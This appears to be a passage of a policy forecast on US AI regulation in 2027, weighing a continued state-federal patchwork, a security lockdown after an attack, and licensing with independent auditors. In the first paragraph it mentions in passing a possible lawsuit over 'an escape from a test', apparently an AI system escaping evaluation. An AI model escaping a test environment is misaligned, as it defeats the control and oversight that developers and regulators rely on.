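The most likely outcome for the first half of 2027 is that the present mixture continues. The federal government would review closed models informally, companies would choose their own auditors, and states would make rules and bring lawsuits. Towns would keep limiting construction, and open models would stay months behind the frontier. Signs of this outcome would include a presidential veto of an AI bill because it left state laws in force, more states adopting audits like those in Illinois, and an attorney general outside California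 suing over an escape from a test.

Another serious attack could bring a security lockdown instead, and this is the most likely outcome if the attack comes before Congress passes a law. The president would not need to wait for Congress, because export controls already exist and the Defense Production Act gives him some power over companies that the military considers essential. Officials would decide privately who could use the best models and might pressure cloud companies that host open ones. Chinese open models would probably still circulate abroad. Signs of a lockdown would include reviews that regularly last longer than 30 days, secret test results and cloud companies needing permission to host a model.

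Licensing with independent auditors would take longer and is less likely in 2027, because it needs Republican votes and several new institutions. Congress would set the conditions for release, private bodies would do much of the checking, and states would keep at least some of their stricter rules. Developers of open models would have to pass the same checks before publishing. Licensing would be more accountable than a lockdown, because the criteria would be public and developers could challenge a refusal. An early sign of a move towards licensing would be Representative Obernolte's support for the revised FRONTIER Act, or a compromise that overrides state laws only on safety testing.
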